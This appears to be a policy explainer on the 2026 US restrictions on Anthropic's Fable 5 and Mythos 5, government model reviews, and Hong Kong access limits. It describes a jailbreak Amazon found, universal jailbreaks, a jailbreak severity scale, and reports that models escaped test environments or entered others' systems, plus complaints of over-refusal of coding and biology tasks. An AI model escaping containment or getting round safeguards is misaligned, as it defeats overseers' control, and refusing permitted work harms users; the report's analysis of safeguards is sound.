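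FAR.AI proposes a fixed minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to resist a published set of common attack types. A government could use such a test when buying AI services, and any competent laboratory could run it. Developers can prepare for a published test without making their models much safer against new attacks, and FAR.AI says passing does not prove a model is secure. Failing is more informative, because it means the developer has not adopted defenses that its competitors already use.

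A regulator could combine these standards by requiring a model to pass the fixed test, then giving independent experts a set number of hours to look for a universal jailbreak, and holding the provider to a deadline for fixing whatever they found. The experts could get more time with models that would be more dangerous without safeguards. This would address the officials' concern about Mythos without requiring the provider to block every jailbreak.

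## On what terms did the models return?

The Commerce Department let both models return without the unbreakable safeguards that some officials had reportedly demanded. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic added a filter against the technique Amazon had found and promised the government more access to its future models.

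### The June 26 list

Lutnick addressed his first letter to Dario Amodei and his second to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer. Brown had met Lutnick and other senior officials in the days before the second letter. People familiar with the talks said that Amodei had taken a hands-off role and that this reduced friction between the two sides (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

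Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He named those partners in an annex. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, and a source told Reuters that many were Fortune 500 companies. Anthropic described them as organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". But the next day, Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) pointed out that the administration had not revealed which companies it had picked or why.

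The list had roughly half as many organizations as the approximately 200 that had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, and it left out every foreign member. The European Union was also still waiting for access. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export order took it away days later.

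The terms were less restrictive for foreign employees than for foreign organizations. A foreign researcher at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 without a license, and so could a Brazilian engineer at a listed American bank, but not one at an unlisted bank.

The June 12 letter had never barred Americans in the United States from using either model, so on paper a listed organization mainly gained permission for its foreign staff. In practice, listed organizations regained access to the model, while unlisted American organizations did not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

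Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change", Axios reports. He also left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic was allowed to use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Commerce may have reasoned that it could vet the users of Mythos 5 but had to rely on the filters for Fable 5.

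### The June 30 lifting

Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though no law required him to approve it.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 and became available on outside cloud services soon after. Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it before paying extra, but the limit seems to have been a commercial decision, not a term of the settlement.

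Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give it to anyone, but on June 30 it said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the rest of Glasswing's members, both American and foreign. Access for foreign members now depended on an informal understanding instead of a license.

### What changed in Fable 5

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to catch the behavior described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's announcement, the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may provide information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%. At a 99% success rate, ten of every 1,000 attempts would get through, compared with one at 99.9%. Anthropic's "over 99%" is consistent with the higher figure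 but does not establish it.

The percentage applies only to "the specific technique" that Amazon used. Someone who used a different technique, or varied this one enough, might succeed much more often.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. This is a strange remedy for the reported problem, because Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Opus 4.8 could also write the same demonstration attack, as could at least seven other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Someone who repeats Amazon's requests today may get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless it refuses. The new classifier is more useful if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 can find, but Anthropic says that the report exposed no such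 ability.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how many more. Some security professionals had already complained that the original safeguards blocked ordinary defensive work. Within days of the return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users were reporting that Fable 5 restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic biology questions. The coding complaints match Anthropic's prediction. The biology complaints were probably about the broad filter in place since launch. Anthropic said it would spend the coming weeks refining the classifier to "better distinguish genuine misuse from legitimate requests".

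CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought highly of both. If so, Commerce's own testers approved of the safeguards in place when the department issued its order. Yet Kessler cited CAISI when Congress asked him about the analysis behind that order. Anthropic's account and Kessler's answer are compatible if CAISI rated the safeguards highly but found the models' abilities alarming. FAR.AI's July tests, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, independently support the new safeguards but provide no evidence about the old ones.

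### The four commitments

Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- **Early access and evaluation.** Government testers will get models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work beside them.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, give them its new safeguards to test, and show them its reports on threats before publication. It will also join a federal clearinghouse for software flaws.
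- **Joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and supply a "significant" amount of computing power.
- **A common standard.** It will work with officials and competitors toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic was already doing some of this. It had been letting the government test models before release for nearly two years, and it presented the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The promises include no amounts or penalties, and Anthropic apparently gets to judge which models advance the frontier and which jailbreaks are significant.

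Early access lets officials object before the public has the model, while Anthropic can still easily act on the objection. It does not oblige Anthropic to wait if they object. Lutnick's June 26 letter refers to a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which could mean a firmer obligation, but he did not elaborate.

Anthropic argued that the rules should eventually become law and apply equally to every frontier developer. A company that has just accepted extra duties has a commercial reason to want its competitors to accept them too, but that is not an argument against the idea.

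### How to score a jailbreak

The two sides had spent much of June disagreeing about whether Amazon's finding was a minor bug or a weapon, and had no common measure to settle it. Anthropic therefore proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

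The scale has four parts:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

Anthropic named this the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in a fuller draft published after Fable 5's return. An assessor scores the four parts and adds them up, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor records CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the level given by the total but cannot lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of a quick fix or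 the model having revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

In one hypothetical case, a student tells Fable 5 that a program is a classroom exercise, and the model points out a flaw that it should have declined to look for but that any free scanning tool would have found. In another, someone posts a single prompt on a public forum that gets Fable 5, on the first try, to write working attacks on hospitals, banks and power companies. The attacks are good enough to speed up the work of professional hackers.

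| | Classroom trick | Public attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because a free tool does the same | 4, because it speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | Maximum |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Maximum |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Maximum |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Anthropic could log the student's trick and fix it in a routine update, or leave it alone if a fix would block too many innocent requests. It would need to act on the public prompt immediately. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It would also have to tell the government under its information-sharing commitment.

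Suppose instead that a researcher had needed months to find that second prompt and had reported it only to Anthropic. Its discoverability score would fall to zero. The prompt would still be dangerous, but Anthropic would have more time to build a careful fix before attackers found it.

By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's bypass would rank at or near the bottom of the scale, because many weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic helped write the scale and benefits from this result, so some suspicion is reasonable. Still, it is sensible to measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do. An official who disagreed with the ranking would have to dispute whether those other models really matched Fable 5.

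Because a jailbreak's severity is scored against existing tools, the score falls as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had led a model to Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. This correctly measures the danger added by Fable 5, but hacking tools in general could become far more dangerous without any single jailbreak ever getting a high score.

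It also matters who does the scoring. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, and decide alone how quickly to fix them. A shared scale would make those disputes clearer but would not resolve them if the company whose model failed also decided the final score.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a later version, a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. Support from an industry body makes the idea less of an Anthropic project. But it was still a proposal, and no government is publicly known to have adopted either version as a test for when to restrict a model.

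### What became of the original demands

Officials had named several conditions for the models' return in June, and the settlement met only the mildest one. Sacks had asked Anthropic to fix the reported flaw, and the new classifier fixes it about as well as anyone could expect.

Officials in effect dropped their demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass, though none is known to have withdrawn it publicly. Commerce lifted the controls while Anthropic still held that probably no model could meet that demand.

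Another condition depended on the government rather than Anthropic. On June 12 an official told Axios' *Scoop* that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The lockdown lasted 18 days. Officials may have used the time to do this, but they did not give it as a reason for lifting the controls.

Commerce also dropped the nationality rule entirely, which is the hardest part of the settlement to explain. Lutnick had justified the rule by the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. The new classifier checks requests, not users' identities, so it would not single out a Russian officer using a stolen login. Officials may have feared foreign users only because of the jailbreak, and been satisfied once Anthropic blocked it. That would explain the decision on Fable 5, but not the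 one on Mythos 5, which answers cybersecurity questions by design. Mythos 5's main protection was the choice of customers, and it is unclear what replaced the June 26 list once the license requirement was gone. None of Anthropic's four commitments mentions telling officials who its customers are, although that issue had angered the administration in the spring.

Much of the agreement stayed private. Reporters saw the June 26 letter, but the administration did not explain how it had evaluated the "diversion risks" that Lutnick mentioned or what persuaded him that the safeguards were adequate. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had been required to do. Anthropic's announcement four days after the letter gave technical details for Fable 5, but it presents only the company's account of the negotiation.

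Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concluded that Anthropic had returned to roughly its position before the order, apart from its promise to cooperate more closely. That is true of its products, but the government's position improved more, because it showed that it could get a leading model taken offline within hours and kept all the powers it used. Bove notes that Anthropic now faces this risk as it plans to sell shares to the public.

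Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, called the lifting of the restrictions "good news" but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode. He wrote on LinkedIn that the Biden administration's proposed AI rules had been "flawed and overly complex", but that companies could at least have predicted what the government would do. He also pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. This is a fair challenge to the security rationale, since a country that can buy the chips can use them to train its own models.

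## Did the restrictions extend to other companies and later models?

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because the government had asked it to limit access. The request was not an export-control order, and the limits lasted 13 days. Over the summer, officials set up a standing, formally voluntary process for reviewing new models. They have kept its rules private.

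### Executive Order 14409

The federal government was already arranging to test new models before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in early May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. Tom's Hardware reports that a draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump abandoned that draft in May, and the version he signed allows up to 30 days.

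Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes how a review should work. Several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they jointly choose "trusted partners" to get the model early.

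The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to its trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The public normally gets the model later than the partners do. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that the delay for the public can therefore be longer than 30 days.

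The order's test covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. The threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot know where it lies. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warns that this secrecy gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

The order's promise about licensing gives developers limited protection. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies cannot use section 3 to create a license. But section 5 preserves the powers Congress has given each department, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer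 could not sue the government for breaking the promise.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and Sam Altman had met White House officials in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 companies.

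The preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick let more than 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. The limits covered all three versions of OpenAI's model: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, which balanced power and efficiency; and Luna, designed to be fast and cheap. Officials worried about hacking had an obvious reason to restrict Sol, but much less reason to restrict Luna, unless they had not finished testing it.

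OpenAI thought Sol was less dangerous than the restrictions implied. It said the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks", and fell short of the "critical" level in the company's own safety rules. In a blog post, OpenAI wrote that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. The company accepted the limits anyway because it considered them the best route to a broad release within weeks, and it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

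CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. All three versions went on general release on July 9.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | Export-control letter | Request to the company |
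| When it acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who went without | On paper, foreigners; in practice, everyone | Everyone except about 20 companies |
| How long the public waited | 19 days | 13 days |
| How it ended | Commerce lifted the controls | OpenAI launched after further tests |

The White House disputed that it had given any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

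This is correct as a statement of law, but it leaves out much of what happened. OpenAI said the government had approved the companies in the preview, and that officials supported a wider launch if the extra tests raised no concerns. OpenAI also made clear that it would have preferred a different kind of release. Lutnick had been less careful a week earlier, when he wrote of approving Fable 5.

A single safety standard does not easily explain both cases. In June, some officials reportedly wanted Fable 5 to stay offline until nobody could bypass its safeguards. GPT-5.6 went on general release three weeks later, although Britain's AI Security Institute had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks before the launch. OpenAI says it dealt with those attacks, which may have satisfied CAISI. But Anthropic had also offered to keep repairing its model, and no outside tester had reported a universal jailbreak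 of Fable 5.

### Who gets a model early

An organization that gets a new model early can find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers have the same tool. A bank on the list of trusted partners might have several weeks' advantage over one that is not. The order requires developers and the government to choose these partners together but gives no criteria.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that without criteria nobody can properly judge whether an organization is eligible. She proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organization does. A hospital network or a water company could then apply by showing that people depend on its systems, even if it had no existing relationship with an AI company or a senior official.

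Another part of the order favors wider access, directing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organizations usually have few security staff, so they may benefit most from a model that finds flaws. They were also unlikely to be included in a preview limited to 20 companies.

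If 20 companies use similar models to search the same popular program for flaws, they may all report the same bug to the few people who maintain it. The order therefore gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join, is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent.

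Anthropic promised to join the clearinghouse when its models returned. A clearinghouse that worked well would strengthen the case for giving powerful models to more defenders, since they would have somewhere to report the flaws they found. It would also hold a list of serious unrepaired flaws that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

The order set the same 30-day deadline, July 2, for agencies to prioritize defending the government's national security systems. The deadline may help explain the length of the Anthropic shutdown, which one official had linked to that work. Commerce lifted the controls two days before the deadline, though the timing could be a coincidence.

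### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary review process. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not describe the result. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day, officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

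Only participating companies were to receive the details, three sources told Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed at the meetings nevertheless described some of the contents to Axios:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
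- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment. There are limits on which employees can use it, and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because its abilities and safeguards can change late in development, and a test of an early version may reveal little about the one the public will use. But if testers find a serious problem at that stage, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned launch.

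The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Because nobody can recall published weights, a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. In theory, a developer could avoid review by publishing its weights, though few companies would give away their best product for that reason. Officials may have judged that restricting open models would hurt American developers while Chinese ones continued to publish theirs. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that at the same August 4 meeting, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

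There is a good argument for keeping the hacking tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed account of what worries the NSA might help an attacker. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review takes or who conducts it, and the White House did not claim this material was classified. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

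Critics with different politics objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reports in a Fortune newsletter that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies are allowed to read. Smaller AI developers also have a practical complaint. Semafor found that people in the industry expected companies outside the briefings to stay out of the reviews, because those companies did not know what they would be agreeing to.

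By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating developer can share its model with a foreign government. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, so the last answer could affect how much outside testing a model gets.

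### Gemini 4 Argon and other later models

Google took part in reviews before the framework existed. On July 21, it said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it, Forlini reports.

Google launched its larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access around October 1. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first offered vetted cyber defenders a version without the usual guardrails through its Fairwind Program. International Business Times UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Google withheld wider access until it had done more safety and performance testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published later that month, covers independent testing and the Fairwind Program.

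This resembles the GPT-5.6 preview, but that is not evidence that officials asked for it. Companies have their own reasons to release a model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview almost two months before the executive order.

A wide launch would be equally poor evidence that the government had not been involved, because the order does not require developers to announce that they submitted a model for review. The same caution applies to later models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Only a statement from the company or from officials could establish that the government influenced how one of them was released.

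Outsiders cannot easily tell whether BIS has sent another export-control letter about a model, because BIS does not announce these letters. They learned of the June letter from Anthropic. A letter about an unreleased model, or one that named a few foreign customers, might go unnoticed.

### The September accord and its deadlines

By September the administration had a different worry, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of a test environment or got into other people's computer systems. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI.

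*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have. The company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outsider should then assess those controls, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved.

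None of these layers governs who may use a model or requires a company to show it to the government before release. The accord is mainly about accidents inside the companies. Restricting access by nationality would not prevent these, because a model can break out of a test before it has any customers.

The accord adds no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei told reporters that the document was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later. Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils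 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, the six companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
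- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

These commitments are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules on who can do the work, but her question is fair when each company picks and pays its own assessor.

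### Does this amount to a licensing system?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and Conner also calls it de facto licensing. On this view, the process is hardly voluntary when the government can punish a company that declines. Commerce had shown in June what it could do to Anthropic, and Kessler warned Congress in July about developers that bypass the reviews. TechTarget adds that the process may not be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or hope to.

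The threat remains even though the June order's legality is doubtful. A company might eventually win in court, but its product could be offline for months in the meantime. This may explain why OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval while saying publicly that it was a bad way to release a model.

The administration can reasonably reply that developers were letting the government test their models before anyone had threatened them. Developers also gain something from the testing, because government testers have classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work. The order caps the review at 30 days, and a developer that has heard nothing by then can release its model, whereas under a real licensing system it would usually have to keep waiting.

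Each description fits some developers better than others. For the few American companies that sell hosted access to the most capable models, the process probably works much like licensing. An order could interrupt their large businesses, and they have seen this happen to Anthropic. The framework does not apply to developers that publish their weights. Foreign developers have little reason to take part, and the export rules BIS used against Anthropic would usually give the agency less power over models built and hosted abroad.

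The evidence for the stronger claim also dates from before the framework was finished, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Officials may since have settled into quick technical reviews that companies do not mind, or they may have made more demands like those of June. Outsiders cannot tell which because of the secrecy. It would be a better test if a developer released a covered model without offering it for review, because the administration would then have to carry out its threat or drop it.

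Even if the process works as licensing, it lacks most of the protections that a licensing law would normally include. An applicant for an ordinary license could read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and perhaps appeal, while a developer under review has only the framework's private terms and the officials' goodwill. The missing protections matter little while officials are satisfied, but they would matter a great deal to a small company that had no senior contacts in Washington and needed to know why its launch was on hold.

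The critics object to the secrecy but want different remedies. Thierer opposes the licensing itself. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal system for overseeing these models. She argues that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan.

Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, would keep the present system and add a check on the NSA, whose director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it. She suggests having federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They could catch technical mistakes. But because they depend on the Defense Department,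 which includes the NSA, a developer that suspected the government of treating it unfairly would have little reason to regard them as neutral.

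## Why did banks cut off staff in Hong Kong?

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase stopped their staff in Hong Kong from using Claude because of the wording of their contracts with Anthropic, according to Financial Times reports based on unnamed sources. No government is known to have ordered either bank to do it. Both banks declined to comment and neither contract is public, so the best check on the sources is Anthropic's published terms for business customers.

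### Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan

The Financial Times reported in late April 2026 that Goldman had cut off its Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude, which they had been using through an internal AI platform. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the bankers had lost access in recent weeks. According to the Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Goldman had consulted Anthropic, interpreted their contract strictly and concluded that its employees in the city should not use any Anthropic products. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT stayed on the platform.

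The banks are unlikely to have cut off staff because of a quarrel with Anthropic or a low opinion of its model. Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had said in February that the bank and Anthropic were developing AI agents to automate more of the bank's internal work. The Next Web's *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* reports that Anthropic later lined up Goldman to help lead its sale of shares to the public, and that JPMorgan was reportedly working on the deal too.

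JPMorgan's decision to cut off access to Claude in Hong Kong, but not in its other offices, became public on June 18. According to Private Banker International, three people told the Financial Times that Hong Kong staff could no longer select Claude from a menu of approved models, and one of them blamed the usage terms in the bank's license from Anthropic. FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026) cites another source, who said the problem was an explicit ban on using the models in Greater China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

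### What Anthropic's terms require

Anthropic supports Claude only in the places it lists publicly. In April 2026, its *Where can I access Claude?* page listed Singapore, Japan and Taiwan, but not Hong Kong, Macau or mainland China. "Greater China" usually includes Taiwan, so the phrase is too broad to describe the public policy, though a bank's own contract may use it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Financial Times that Claude had never been officially "supported" in Hong Kong. If so, Anthropic did not withdraw Claude from the city in 2026. The banks stopped staff from using it in a place that was not on the public list of supported locations.

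Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with Anthropic's policy on supported regions. "Users" include the customer's "end users", which would naturally cover a bank's employees.

The penalty helps explain why a bank would read this strictly. If Anthropic reasonably believes that "any User" is breaking the regional policy, it may suspend the customer's access to "any portion or all of the Services", and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses from the suspension. In principle, thousands of programmers in New York could lose access because of one analyst in Hong Kong. A large bank may well have negotiated more lenient terms, but it would still have little reason to risk a company-wide suspension to keep one office's access.

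Anthropic's September 2025 rule against companies majority-owned by entities in unsupported regions does not explain either case, because Goldman and JPMorgan are American. Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Read literally, it would also exclude the London subsidiary of a Hong Kong company, because Hong Kong is an unsupported region.

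OpenAI had already restricted traffic from China to its API in 2024, as Private Banker International notes. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's block the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, which is true at most of limits based on ownership.

### How staff used a model that was not offered in the city

Multinational companies had been able to give Hong Kong staff access to American models through global contracts and servers outside China. Suppose a banker in Hong Kong uses the bank's internal platform to check some code. The request travels over the bank's private network to a server in Singapore, which forwards it to Anthropic under a contract signed in New York. If Anthropic checks only the network address, geofencing does not block the request because it appears to come from Singapore.

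Global companies routinely send traffic through a few central data centers, so the bank may not be trying to deceive anyone. Whether its use is allowed depends on whose location counts under the contract. A generous reading would allow it because the customer is in New York and the server is in Singapore, both of which are on Anthropic's list, while a strict reading would rule it out because the person using Claude is in Hong Kong.

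The strict reading fits the published terms better because they cover users as well as the customer. A regional limit would also achieve little if companies could satisfy it by moving a server.

Chinese companies were using similar routes, which gave Anthropic a reason to enforce the limit. Now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report from July, says companies including the Chinese fintech group Ant reached Anthropic's tools through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries. Five ByteDance employees said their company did not itself help them get access but had begun reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

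An American bank is a much less worrying customer than a company trying to hide its ownership. One of the main fears about use in China is distillation, which means training another model on the answers of an existing one. This takes a large number of questions, which a bank could notice on its own platform. Anthropic could reasonably make an exception for the foreign offices of trusted employers, but its published terms do not include one.

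### How OpenAI and Google compare

None of the three companies lists Hong Kong among the places where developers can use its standard programming interface, but Google offers other ways to use its models there.

| Provider | Hong Kong on the developer list? | Access the provider offers there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | None on its public list |
| OpenAI | No | None on its public list |
| Google | No | Gemini web app; the Vertex AI cloud service for businesses |

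OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* warns that using or offering its services in an unlisted place "may result in your account being blocked or suspended". ChatGPT was still officially unavailable in Hong Kong in November 2026, although OpenAI was by then seeking advertising from businesses there, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ChatGPT isn't available in Hong Kong. But OpenAI is open for business*.

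Google, by contrast, announced on March 16, 2026, that it would open the Gemini web app to everyone in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). Google's developer tools are available only in listed places, and it directs people elsewhere to try Gemini through Vertex AI.

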